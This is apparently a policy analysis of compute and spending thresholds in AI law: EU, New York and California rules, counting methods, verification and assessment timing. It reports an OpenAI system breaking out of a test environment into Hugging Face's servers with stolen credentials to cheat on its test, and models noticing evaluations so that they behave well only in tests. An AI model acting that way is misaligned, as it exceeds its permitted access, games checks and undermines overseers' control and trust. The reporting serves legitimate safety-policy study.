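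This error can be very large. AlphaGo Zero, an older system, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it afterwards. Language models have moved in the same direction, though not nearly as far. The same study estimates that one kind of later training, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as the main run for Meta's Llama 3. For DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model trained to reason, later training took about 20% of the total.

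Reinforcement learning often relies on a second model, called a reward model, to score the first model's answers. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train the reward model, as well as the compute used for safety tests and for experiments that only informed the researchers.

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has written. If the data is private, the provider must count the computing used to produce it, including the computing used for any data it threw away. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the computing for all 100. If the data is publicly available, the provider can leave this computing out, because it may be impossible to tell synthetic text from the rest of the internet.

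This gives companies an incentive to publish their synthetic data, which could lower their total but would also give the data to competitors. Erben and colleagues would instead exclude data that other developers could reuse, even if it is private, and count data that depends on the current state of the model in training, such as AlphaGo Zero's games. Their distinction is closer to what makes the data valuable, but an inspector could more easily check whether a dataset is online.

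They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute. They argue that the resulting error is small compared with the gaps between thresholds, which differ by factors of ten. That is true for most models, but a 5% difference puts the example run over the threshold.

### Merged and distilled models

Developers sometimes combine the parameters of two trained models, for instance by averaging them. The Commission requires the provider to count the compute used to train both. Merging two models that took 6 × 10^25 operations each therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26, even if the merged model is hardly better than either. Erben and colleagues worry that such rules could discourage a useful technique.

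The guidelines don't cover merged models that share an ancestor. Suppose a company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, makes two copies, trains each with another 10^25 operations and merges them. The total is 9 × 10^25 if the base model counts once and 1.6 × 10^26 if it counts twice. Counting it once makes more sense, since the company trained it only once.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate private outputs, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose the example model, after its later training, generates 2 trillion tokens, and a model with 50 billion parameters trains on those and 8 trillion others. Generating the 2 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and training the smaller model takes 3 × 10^24. The total of 4.6 × 10^24 is less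 than half the European threshold. Counting the larger model's training as well would raise the total to about 1.05 × 10^26.

Under a separate rule, New York's original law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. With the same chips at $2 an hour, the student model's final training run would cost about $4.2 million, so the model would be exempt if only that run counted. Including the cost of generating the outputs used to train it would raise the total to about $6.4 million, above the threshold. The 2026 amendment removed this rule as well.

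### Where the totals differ

New York's and California's laws include the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in a model's compute total. They don't mention synthetic data, reward models or failed experiments, and the word "include" leaves open whether anything else counts. The table applies the European and American wording to a hypothetical model.

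| Computing | Operations | Commission's guidelines | New York and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.6 × 10^25 | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.2 × 10^25 | Included | Included |
| Writing private synthetic data | 0.8 × 10^25 | Included | Unclear |
| Training a reward model | 0.1 × 10^25 | Excluded | Unclear |
| Failed experiments | 1.5 × 10^25 | Excluded | Unclear |
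| Total | | 1.06 × 10^26 | 9.8 × 10^25 to 1.22 × 10^26 |

The model is far above the European threshold under any counting method. In the American states, whether the law applies depends on items that legislators didn't mention. Under the narrowest reading, the company is exempt, but it would be covered if a court adopted the Commission's method.

### The one-third rule

In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the example model, that threshold is 3.2 × 10^25 operations, not counting its later training. A hospital software firm that fine-tunes the model on medical records would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would have no duties as a model provider.

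The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so under a fixed limit a modifier would become the provider of a large model more easily than of a small one. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a model above the systemic-risk threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For the example model, this is about a tenth of the normal limit, so a company planning a big modification has good reason to find out the original figure.

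SB 1047 used a fixed threshold instead. It would have applied to anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model.

The European and New York rules can lead to opposite results. Suppose one company trains the example model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25. In Europe, the second company becomes the provider and must assess the model's risks, because it has used more than a third of the original compute. The finished model's total of 1.36 × 10^26 operations is above New York's threshold, but to count as a frontier developer there, a company must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. Neither company meets this condition, so on a literal reading New York's law doesn't cover them.

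The European rule also has a gap. If three companies modify a model in turn, and each adds 30% to the compute used so far, the total more than doubles without any of them becoming the provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications now meet the one-third test and describes it as mainly a rule for the future. The test is only an indication, so the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant if it greatly changed what the model can do.

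### Who can check the figure

Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute total that the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect undeclared training runs.

The simplest check is to ask for both calculations, one based on the model and one on the chips. If a company reports 8 × 10^24 operations from the model but its chips could have done 3 × 10^25 in the same period, it needs to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, such as failed runs or chips running at a lower share of their peak speed. A regulator can also compare the model's test results with those of others trained on similar compute. An unusually good result might mean that the company underreported its compute or that its engineers found a better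 method.

Cloud companies have more direct evidence, because their billing records already show which chips each customer used and for how long. In research that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud companies may also object to sharing information about their clients, and Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to demand this information.

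Cloud records don't cover a developer's own data centres, but electricity meters do, at least roughly. If each of the 30,000 chips in the example drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would use 45 megawatts for three months. A regulator would notice a load of that size but couldn't tell from it whether the chips were training a model, answering users' questions or simulating the climate.

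Counters on the chips themselves would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 chip already has some, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Training across several data centres makes a run's total compute harder to verify. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as a shortage of power at any one site. The legal total is still the sum of the work at every site, but each operator sees only its own part. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that this could hide the full scale of a run from the government, though it notes that coordinating distant sites is technically difficult. Only the developer is sure to know the total, so the duty to calculate it has to fall on the developer.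 A regulator who wanted to confirm it would need records from all the operators.

Audits can help, but mainly with companies that already accept that they are covered. Starting in 2028, an Illinois auditor will be able to read a large developer's internal documents. A company that puts its total at 9.8 × 10^25 doesn't have to hire an auditor, so no auditor will catch an error in that figure.

An authority that can question companies on both sides of the threshold is better placed to find such errors. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know about unreported training runs. If a provider crosses the threshold without notifying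 the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The provider's duties then date from when the model qualified, so staying silent gives it no legal exemption.

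## How well compute and spending pick out dangerous models

Even an exact compute total helps a regulator only if models with high totals tend to be the dangerous ones. This requires that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm. Researchers already disputed both claims in 2024, and the link between capability and the size of a single training run has weakened a lot since then.

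### Heim and Koessler's argument

Heim and Koessler use scaling laws to connect compute with danger. As developers use more compute, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at other tasks too. Greater ability then increases the potential harm in two ways. Many skills, such as finding flaws in software, are useful for both good and bad purposes. People also use a capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more damage.

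Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. A developer can easily estimate total training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm the total without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker, safer model. Because compute costs money, small companies fall below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler accept that testing a model's abilities or estimating its risk directly would track danger better than compute does. But developers can't test a model before it exists, and the number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until release. They therefore want compute used only as a first filter. If a law requires precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, they think the developer should be able to drop them when tests show they are unnecessary.

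It is acceptable for a first filter to flag many harmless models, because they only have to go through some tests. But it must miss few dangerous ones, because later tests are run only on the models it flags. The argument for using a threshold as the first filter therefore depends on how many dangerous models fall below it.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed both links in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the argument for policymakers.

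Hooker disputes the link between compute and ability because developers can improve a model in many other ways, such as cleaning the training data, fine-tuning the model, letting it reason step by step or use tools, or inventing a better design. Some studies have found that models became worse at certain tasks as training compute rose. Small models also often beat big ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

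That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. By the formula in the previous section, a model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A model with 180 billion parameters that trains on 3.5 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^24. The larger model has more than 22 times as many parameters but uses about five times as much compute. Still, if a model can outperform another with a fifth of the compute, a threshold between the two would cover only the weaker one.

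The primer also gives an example from 2012, when Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. This shows how much better graphics chips are for such work, but the two systems may have carried out a similar number of operations, which is what the laws count.

The objection to linking ability with danger is that harm also depends on the training data, the setting in which people use the model and how much safety work the developer has done. Cohere contrasts compute with the birth weight below which doctors treat a newborn as at risk, which has a direct and well-documented link to harm. It warns that developers may focus on staying below a threshold instead of reducing risk, and that regulators may neglect existing harms.

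Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and misdescribed the laws that use them. Their reply is good on the link between ability and danger, because no early measure can show how people will use a model, and European law lets the provider argue that its model is an exception. Their reply is less convincing on the link between compute and ability. They say that compute is directly related to ability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", but developers keep changing both. Heim and Koessler expected these changes to alter the relationship gradually.

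Both sides think that thresholds should change over time and that regulators should also use other measures. They mainly disagree about how much a crude filter would miss, and there was little evidence on that in 2024.

### More ability from the same pretraining

For years OpenAI's main models had grown about a hundredfold with each generation. On that trend, GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It instead used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to OpenAI's shortage of chips and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

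The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as it had before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

The companies have since published figures that show the effect in their own models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies use pretraining loss to limit their own speed. They would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures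 and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives these figures for four OpenAI models. The ability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
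| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their ability scores differ by 22 points. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is much more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Some of the added ability was dangerous. In 2025 o3 reportedly did better than 94% of virologists on an important test, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. A regulator who looked only at pretraining would have had no reason to treat o3 differently from GPT-4o.

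These figures are stronger evidence against Heim and Koessler's proposed threshold than against the actual laws. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because later training usually added only about 1% to the total. The European and American laws also count reinforcement learning, so they include some of what the loss figures leave out. But counting it helps only if it uses a lot of compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model that took 10^25 operations could perform like one that took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, even if the improvements added only a few per cent to the total counted under the law.

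### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's post also gave the clearest evidence so far about missed cases. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

By the definition in the three American state laws, then, some of the most capable models of 2026 were not frontier models.

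Those laws may still cover Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to cover a company, and "most" does not rule out a few. But California requires a published risk summary only for the release of a model above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally release a record-breaking model below it without one. Anthropic has published safety reports on several of its recent models anyway, but a less careful company might not.

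A Claude model trained with 4 × 10^25 floating-point operations would need a full risk assessment under Europe's lower threshold but no risk summary in California.

Compute remains relevant despite the disclosure. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in ability, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use a great deal of compute that isn't counted in any one model's total.

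### Better algorithms and a drifting threshold

An algorithm here means the whole training method, including the model's design, the choice of data and the way the parameters change. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models evaluated with different tests on one scale and estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

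If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take this many after t years:

compute needed = C ÷ g^t

For an ability that takes 10^26 operations at the start, the result is:

| Years later | If the need falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

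At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every four and a half months, so it falls from the American threshold to below the European one in about 15 months. An ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's order introduced that figure, would take about 4 × 10^23 in December 2026. Extrapolating one rate over three years is not very reliable, but even at the threefold rate it would take about 3 × 10^24, which is also below both thresholds.

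Legislatures are slow by comparison. By the time a California bill passed in early 2027 took effect the following January, a developer could match the ability its drafters had in mind with about a sixth of the compute.

Whether lawmakers should keep lowering the threshold depends on what they want it to do. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If they want to examine the most advanced models because nobody understands them yet, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, which Heim and Koessler found were growing fourfold a year. Starting from 10^26, the first aim calls for a threshold of 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and the second for 4 × 10^26, a 24-fold difference. Anthropic's models were at the frontier but still below the threshold, which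 is a problem for both aims.

Lowering the threshold also brings in older models that never had the dangerous ability. A threshold of 4 × 10^23 FLOP would cover the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example even if it had been trained with 2024 methods, which would not have made it dangerous. Judging a model by its compute total therefore also requires considering when it was trained, and no current law does this.

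Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by an estimate of how much algorithms have improved. This would correct for drift in principle, but someone would have to measure the efficiency of each developer's secret methods, and the threshold would lose the simplicity that made compute attractive.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation also keeps a model's compute total low. The total for the student model in the previous section was only 4.6 × 10^24 operations, because that figure excludes the compute used to train its teacher.

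ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Besides using distillation, followers can copy proven efficiency gains, train on the same exercises for less money, or steal secrets. If following closely saves seven months and the sixfold estimate is right, algorithmic improvement alone would cut the compute needed almost threefold over that period.

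A developer working alone gets a weaker model if it uses less compute. But when one company trains a very large model and sells access to it, other developers need less compute to get close to the same level. A compute threshold that covers the first company may therefore miss those that follow a few months later, possibly with weaker safeguards.

In 2025, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far easier to hijack or talk out of their safety rules than similar American models. DeepSeek's latest models at the time were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. The tests measured how strong the models' safeguards were, so they support Hooker's objection that ability is only part of the danger.

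### Computation at the time of use

A model can also give better answers if it does more work on each question, such as writing out a long chain of reasoning before it replies or making many attempts and keeping the best one. Researchers call this inference scaling. The extra work doesn't count toward the training total, because the European rules count only work on the model before release and the American definitions count only training.

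Even extended reasoning takes little computation or money compared with training a model. The example model from the previous section has 400 billion parameters and needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to generate a token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10^14 operations. Reasoning for a million tokens takes 8 × 10^17, which one of the chips in that example could perform in about 33 minutes for about $1.10. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the true cost might be ten times higher. At that higher cost, a user could run a thousand such attempts for about $11,000. Together they would use 8 × 10^20 operations, less than 0.001% of the computation used to train the model.

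Someone with a single dangerous question can therefore pay for more thinking time and get abilities from the model that the developer may never have tested. Neither a threshold on training nor a capability test that gives the model only a few minutes to think can account for this. Extra thinking doesn't make every model dangerous, since a model that knows no virology won't learn it by reasoning for longer. But two people can get very different abilities from the same model, depending on how long they let it think.

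### The Hugging Face break-in and California's review

In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI said the system was looking for secret information it could use to cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the system's safeguards because it was supposed to be isolated.

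Training compute explains only part of this incident. The system needed considerable skill to find and exploit an unknown flaw, but the incident also depended on weaker safeguards and a poorly isolated test environment. A system trained with the same amount of compute would not have affected Hugging Face if the test environment had been properly isolated.

Another gap in California's law is its definition of a reportable incident, which includes only those that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify, however large the model. Companies must report an incident only if the developer or model meets one test and the harm meets another, so lowering the compute threshold alone would not close this gap.

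In September 2026 Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend changes, including a duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, and the governor's office summarised its recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, widen incident reporting, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

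The headline recommendations would make crossing the existing compute threshold, or whatever replaces it, matter much more, though none of them sets a new figure. They have no force until the legislature acts. The governor's office says the standards would apply to "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes them as rules for major developers of advanced models. If the rules cover only major developers, legislators still have to define which companies qualify, and a company wrongly left out would be exempt from testing and shutdown orders as well as paperwork.

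A group of experts that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 had already advised California against relying on size alone. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, reports that it also wanted the state to consider evaluations of a model's risk and its "downstream footprint", meaning how widely its effects spread. Three months after the report, the legislature kept the compute threshold in SB 53 and added a revenue test, which measures the company's size and is at best a rough guide to any one model's footprint.

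### Too many models

A fixed threshold can also cover too much. Chips become cheaper and budgets grow, so each year more companies can afford a training run of a given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (90% ranges). It also forecasts that each year will add more such models than the one before.

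They compared this with a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median number of new models it covered stayed at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, few enough for a regulator with a small staff to examine properly.

In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models were above 10^26, including models from OpenAI and xAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which expected other major companies to follow soon. If "a few" means five, the number has to double every year to reach even 45 by the end of 2028, and nearly triple every year to reach 148. Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to expect the lower end of the range, partly because developers are getting more from smaller runs. Outsiders had also overestimated the compute of Anthropic's models, and forecasts that start from inflated estimates will be too high.

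If the threshold rises with the largest training run so far, a planned model can become exempt without being any less capable. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which took 5 × 10^26 operations. A company planning a run of 10^26 would have to assess it. If a rival then trains a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, and the company no longer has to. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' runs, which is usually secret.

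A high count doesn't prove that a threshold catches models needlessly, either. Because algorithms improve, a model that takes 10^26 operations in 2028 should be much more capable than one that took the same number in 2023. Many of those 45 to 148 models may warrant assessment if the danger depends on what a model can do, but most may not if it depends on whether society has adapted, for instance because software companies have fixed the flaws that such models can find. Heim and Koessler mention this kind of adaptation as a reason to raise a threshold.

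The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models with unnecessary regulation. This burden is much heavier if each model needs a yearly audit than if the developer only has to send a notice.

Bigger models may behave better in some respects. IT之家 reports that in automated tests from Anthropic's recent safety reports, the small Haiku 5.5 had a misalignment score of 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 had a score of 2.67, with two mid-sized models in between. Lower scores are better. Kaplan cautioned that the models have become better at noticing when they are being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect good behavior that is limited to tests. A well-behaved model can also be dangerous if somebody steals it. Still, the scores do not support the idea that risk simply rises with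 size.

### Whether total spending fits better

If much of the progress comes from experiments, a company's total spending on AI may be a better guide to dangerous models than the compute used in one run, because it includes failed runs, researchers and the search for better algorithms. It also avoids the problem in Anthropic's disclosure, since a spending threshold would cover a company that spends billions whether its best model took 10^26 operations or a quarter of that.

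The FRONTIER Act would use such a test for large developers, with a threshold of $1 billion over three years, but would also keep the compute test. A Michigan bill has no compute test. It would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours on the chips in the earlier example, or about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. This is roughly a third of the European threshold and less than a twentieth of the American one, so the bill would probably cover most of the models that California's definition misses.

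A threshold based on spending on a single model goes out of date even faster than one based on compute. If algorithms become six times more efficient in a year and the price of computing falls by 20%, the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 7.5, so a model that costs $100 million today could cost about $13 million next year. A threshold based on a company's total spending should stay useful for longer, because the leading companies have tended to put their savings into more research and larger models.

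The following examples compare the two measures. All four companies are invented.

| Company | Training compute of its main model | AI spending over three years | Above 10^26? | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with an efficient new model | 4 × 10^25 | $10 billion | No | Yes |
| Start-up that puts its money into one big run | 1.2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Yes | No |
| Follower that distils a rival's model | 5 × 10^24 | $200 million | No | No |
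| Advertising company with no general-purpose model | None | $3 billion | No | Yes |

A spending threshold works better for the laboratory, currently the most important case, and a compute threshold works better for the start-up, whose run would cost about $167 million at $2 a chip-hour. A law could avoid needlessly covering the advertising company by applying only to companies that train general-purpose models.

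Spending is also harder to define than the billion-dollar figure suggests. According to one estimate that Transformer cites, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to answering users' questions. A law that counted this spending would cover a company for having many users, while one that excluded it would have to separate research from service on chips used for both. Accountants can do that, but it takes more judgement than estimating training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens.

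Neither threshold covers the follower, whose model may be only a few months behind the laboratory's even though the follower has spent a fiftieth as much. Lowering either threshold enough to cover it would be impractical, because a spending limit below $200 million or a compute limit below 5 × 10^24 would also cover many ordinary companies. A regulator would have to find the follower's model by testing it or by noticing how many people had started to use it.

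## Building a trigger for the assessment of training runs

Neither training compute nor spending identifies every dangerous model, so a drafter will probably need more than one test. The drafter also has to decide when the assessment should happen, because a model can do harm at several stages, the last of which is public release.

### When to assess

Before a training run starts, the developer knows how much compute it plans to use, what data it has collected and who will have access to the trained parameters, or weights, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do. An assessor can only extrapolate from the developer's last model, which can mislead, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had very different abilities after nearly identical pretraining.

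The best time to guard against theft is still before training starts, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company wanted to strengthen the security around the weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but nobody outside the company has a say in that decision.

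In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legally requiring risk assessments. Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model and again before using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The main drawback of an early assessment is delay. If the 30,000 chips in the earlier example stood idle at $2 an hour each, a 30-day review would cost about $43 million. A developer can avoid most of this cost by submitting its plans while the chips are still running other work.

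During training, testers can examine saved copies of the unfinished model. A model that practises computer tasks in reinforcement learning might already break out of a badly isolated system, so monitoring during training can prevent harm that testers could only explain afterwards. But reassuring results halfway through prove little, because the last stages of training can add a lot of ability for little compute. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with much the same access as employees, which would let them follow a run from start to finish. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets.

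Once training ends, testers can measure the finished model. The company's staff usually start using it well before the public does, often giving it access to internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. It could damage the company's systems, for example, or help build a more dangerous successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

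An assessment just before release can examine the product customers will get, including the filters that block dangerous requests. It can prevent misuse by the public, but it comes too late to prevent anything that has already gone wrong inside the company. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and internal use, and safety evidence before release, among the gaps in regulation.

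If a regulator can conduct only one full assessment of each model, it should do so just before internal use. By then testers can measure what the model does, but the model has not yet been used on the company's systems or to develop its successor. A short security review can come before training, and a second check before release can focus on what has changed, such as the safeguards and who will have access. The findings will still go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions, withdraw the conclusions when those assumptions no longer hold, and review the model again after a major change or serious incident.

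### California's November 2026 proposals

California may become the first American state to require assessment throughout training, development and deployment. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends independent testing at all three stages, according to the Governor of California. Licensed private organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, carry out ongoing assessments and send their unredacted findings to state regulators, UA.News reports.

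Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that the companies would have to prove compliance. If they couldn't, a court could bar them from developing more models until they did. This is closer to planning permission than anything in the state laws already passed, although a developer could still start a run without waiting for approval.

The proposed cap on using AI to build better AI would depend on quarterly reports in which companies show how they divided their computing power, including the share that AI systems used for AI research. The state could limit that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This new kind of compute threshold would apply to a company's research rather than to a single model. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by relabelling their work.

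The panel also recommends giving companies 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters. It suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, which now choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation group METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues.

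None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026. Wiblin describes two ways to bring the changes into force before January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect when the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the plans for standards, independent verification, incident reports and shutdown powers, but did not mention the cap on AI research.

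California has decided who may audit AI companies, but not which companies need an audit. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 will require auditors to register from 2029 and let some earn a state credential. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

### Covering the developer

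Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a developer-based trigger in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate the large companies that build frontier models, identifying them by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research rather than by the compute used to train any one model. A company would then remain covered even if its models became more efficient.

This kind of trigger also lets assessors examine how the company guards its weights, who may use an unreleased model and who can stop a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing*, to which Ball and Ramakrishnan contributed, recommends auditing the whole organisation because a test of one model can miss risks that come from the company's computers or its decisions.

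A proposed California ballot initiative, number 25-0034, combines several measures of size. Under the January 2026 text by Alexander Oldham (2026), *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a company would have to do substantial AI research in the state and meet at least two of six tests:

- a market value above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
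- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- more than 500 employees working on AI

Requiring a company to meet two of the six tests is a compromise between requiring all six and requiring any one. A company that meets four would have to fall below three of them to escape, so lowering one figure would not exempt it. A start-up with one huge training run and little else would not be covered unless investors valued it at more than $10 billion.

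To be covered by the initiative, a company would also need to control an AI system above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would set and review at least once a year. Covered companies would have to notify the commission when they expanded their systems' capabilities. The commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances, and some violations could cost a company up to 20% of its California revenue, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

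In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a simpler test. A developer would qualify if it builds models that take more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least yearly. The compute figure is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so it would cover a model like the ones Anthropic disclosed in December if that model took 4 × 10^25 operations.

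A laboratory can qualify under Anthropic's framework through either revenue or spending, so a rich laboratory with no product could qualify. However, it would have to spend more than $1 billion in one year, while the FRONTIER Act counts spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $700 million every year would meet the bill's spending threshold but not the framework's.

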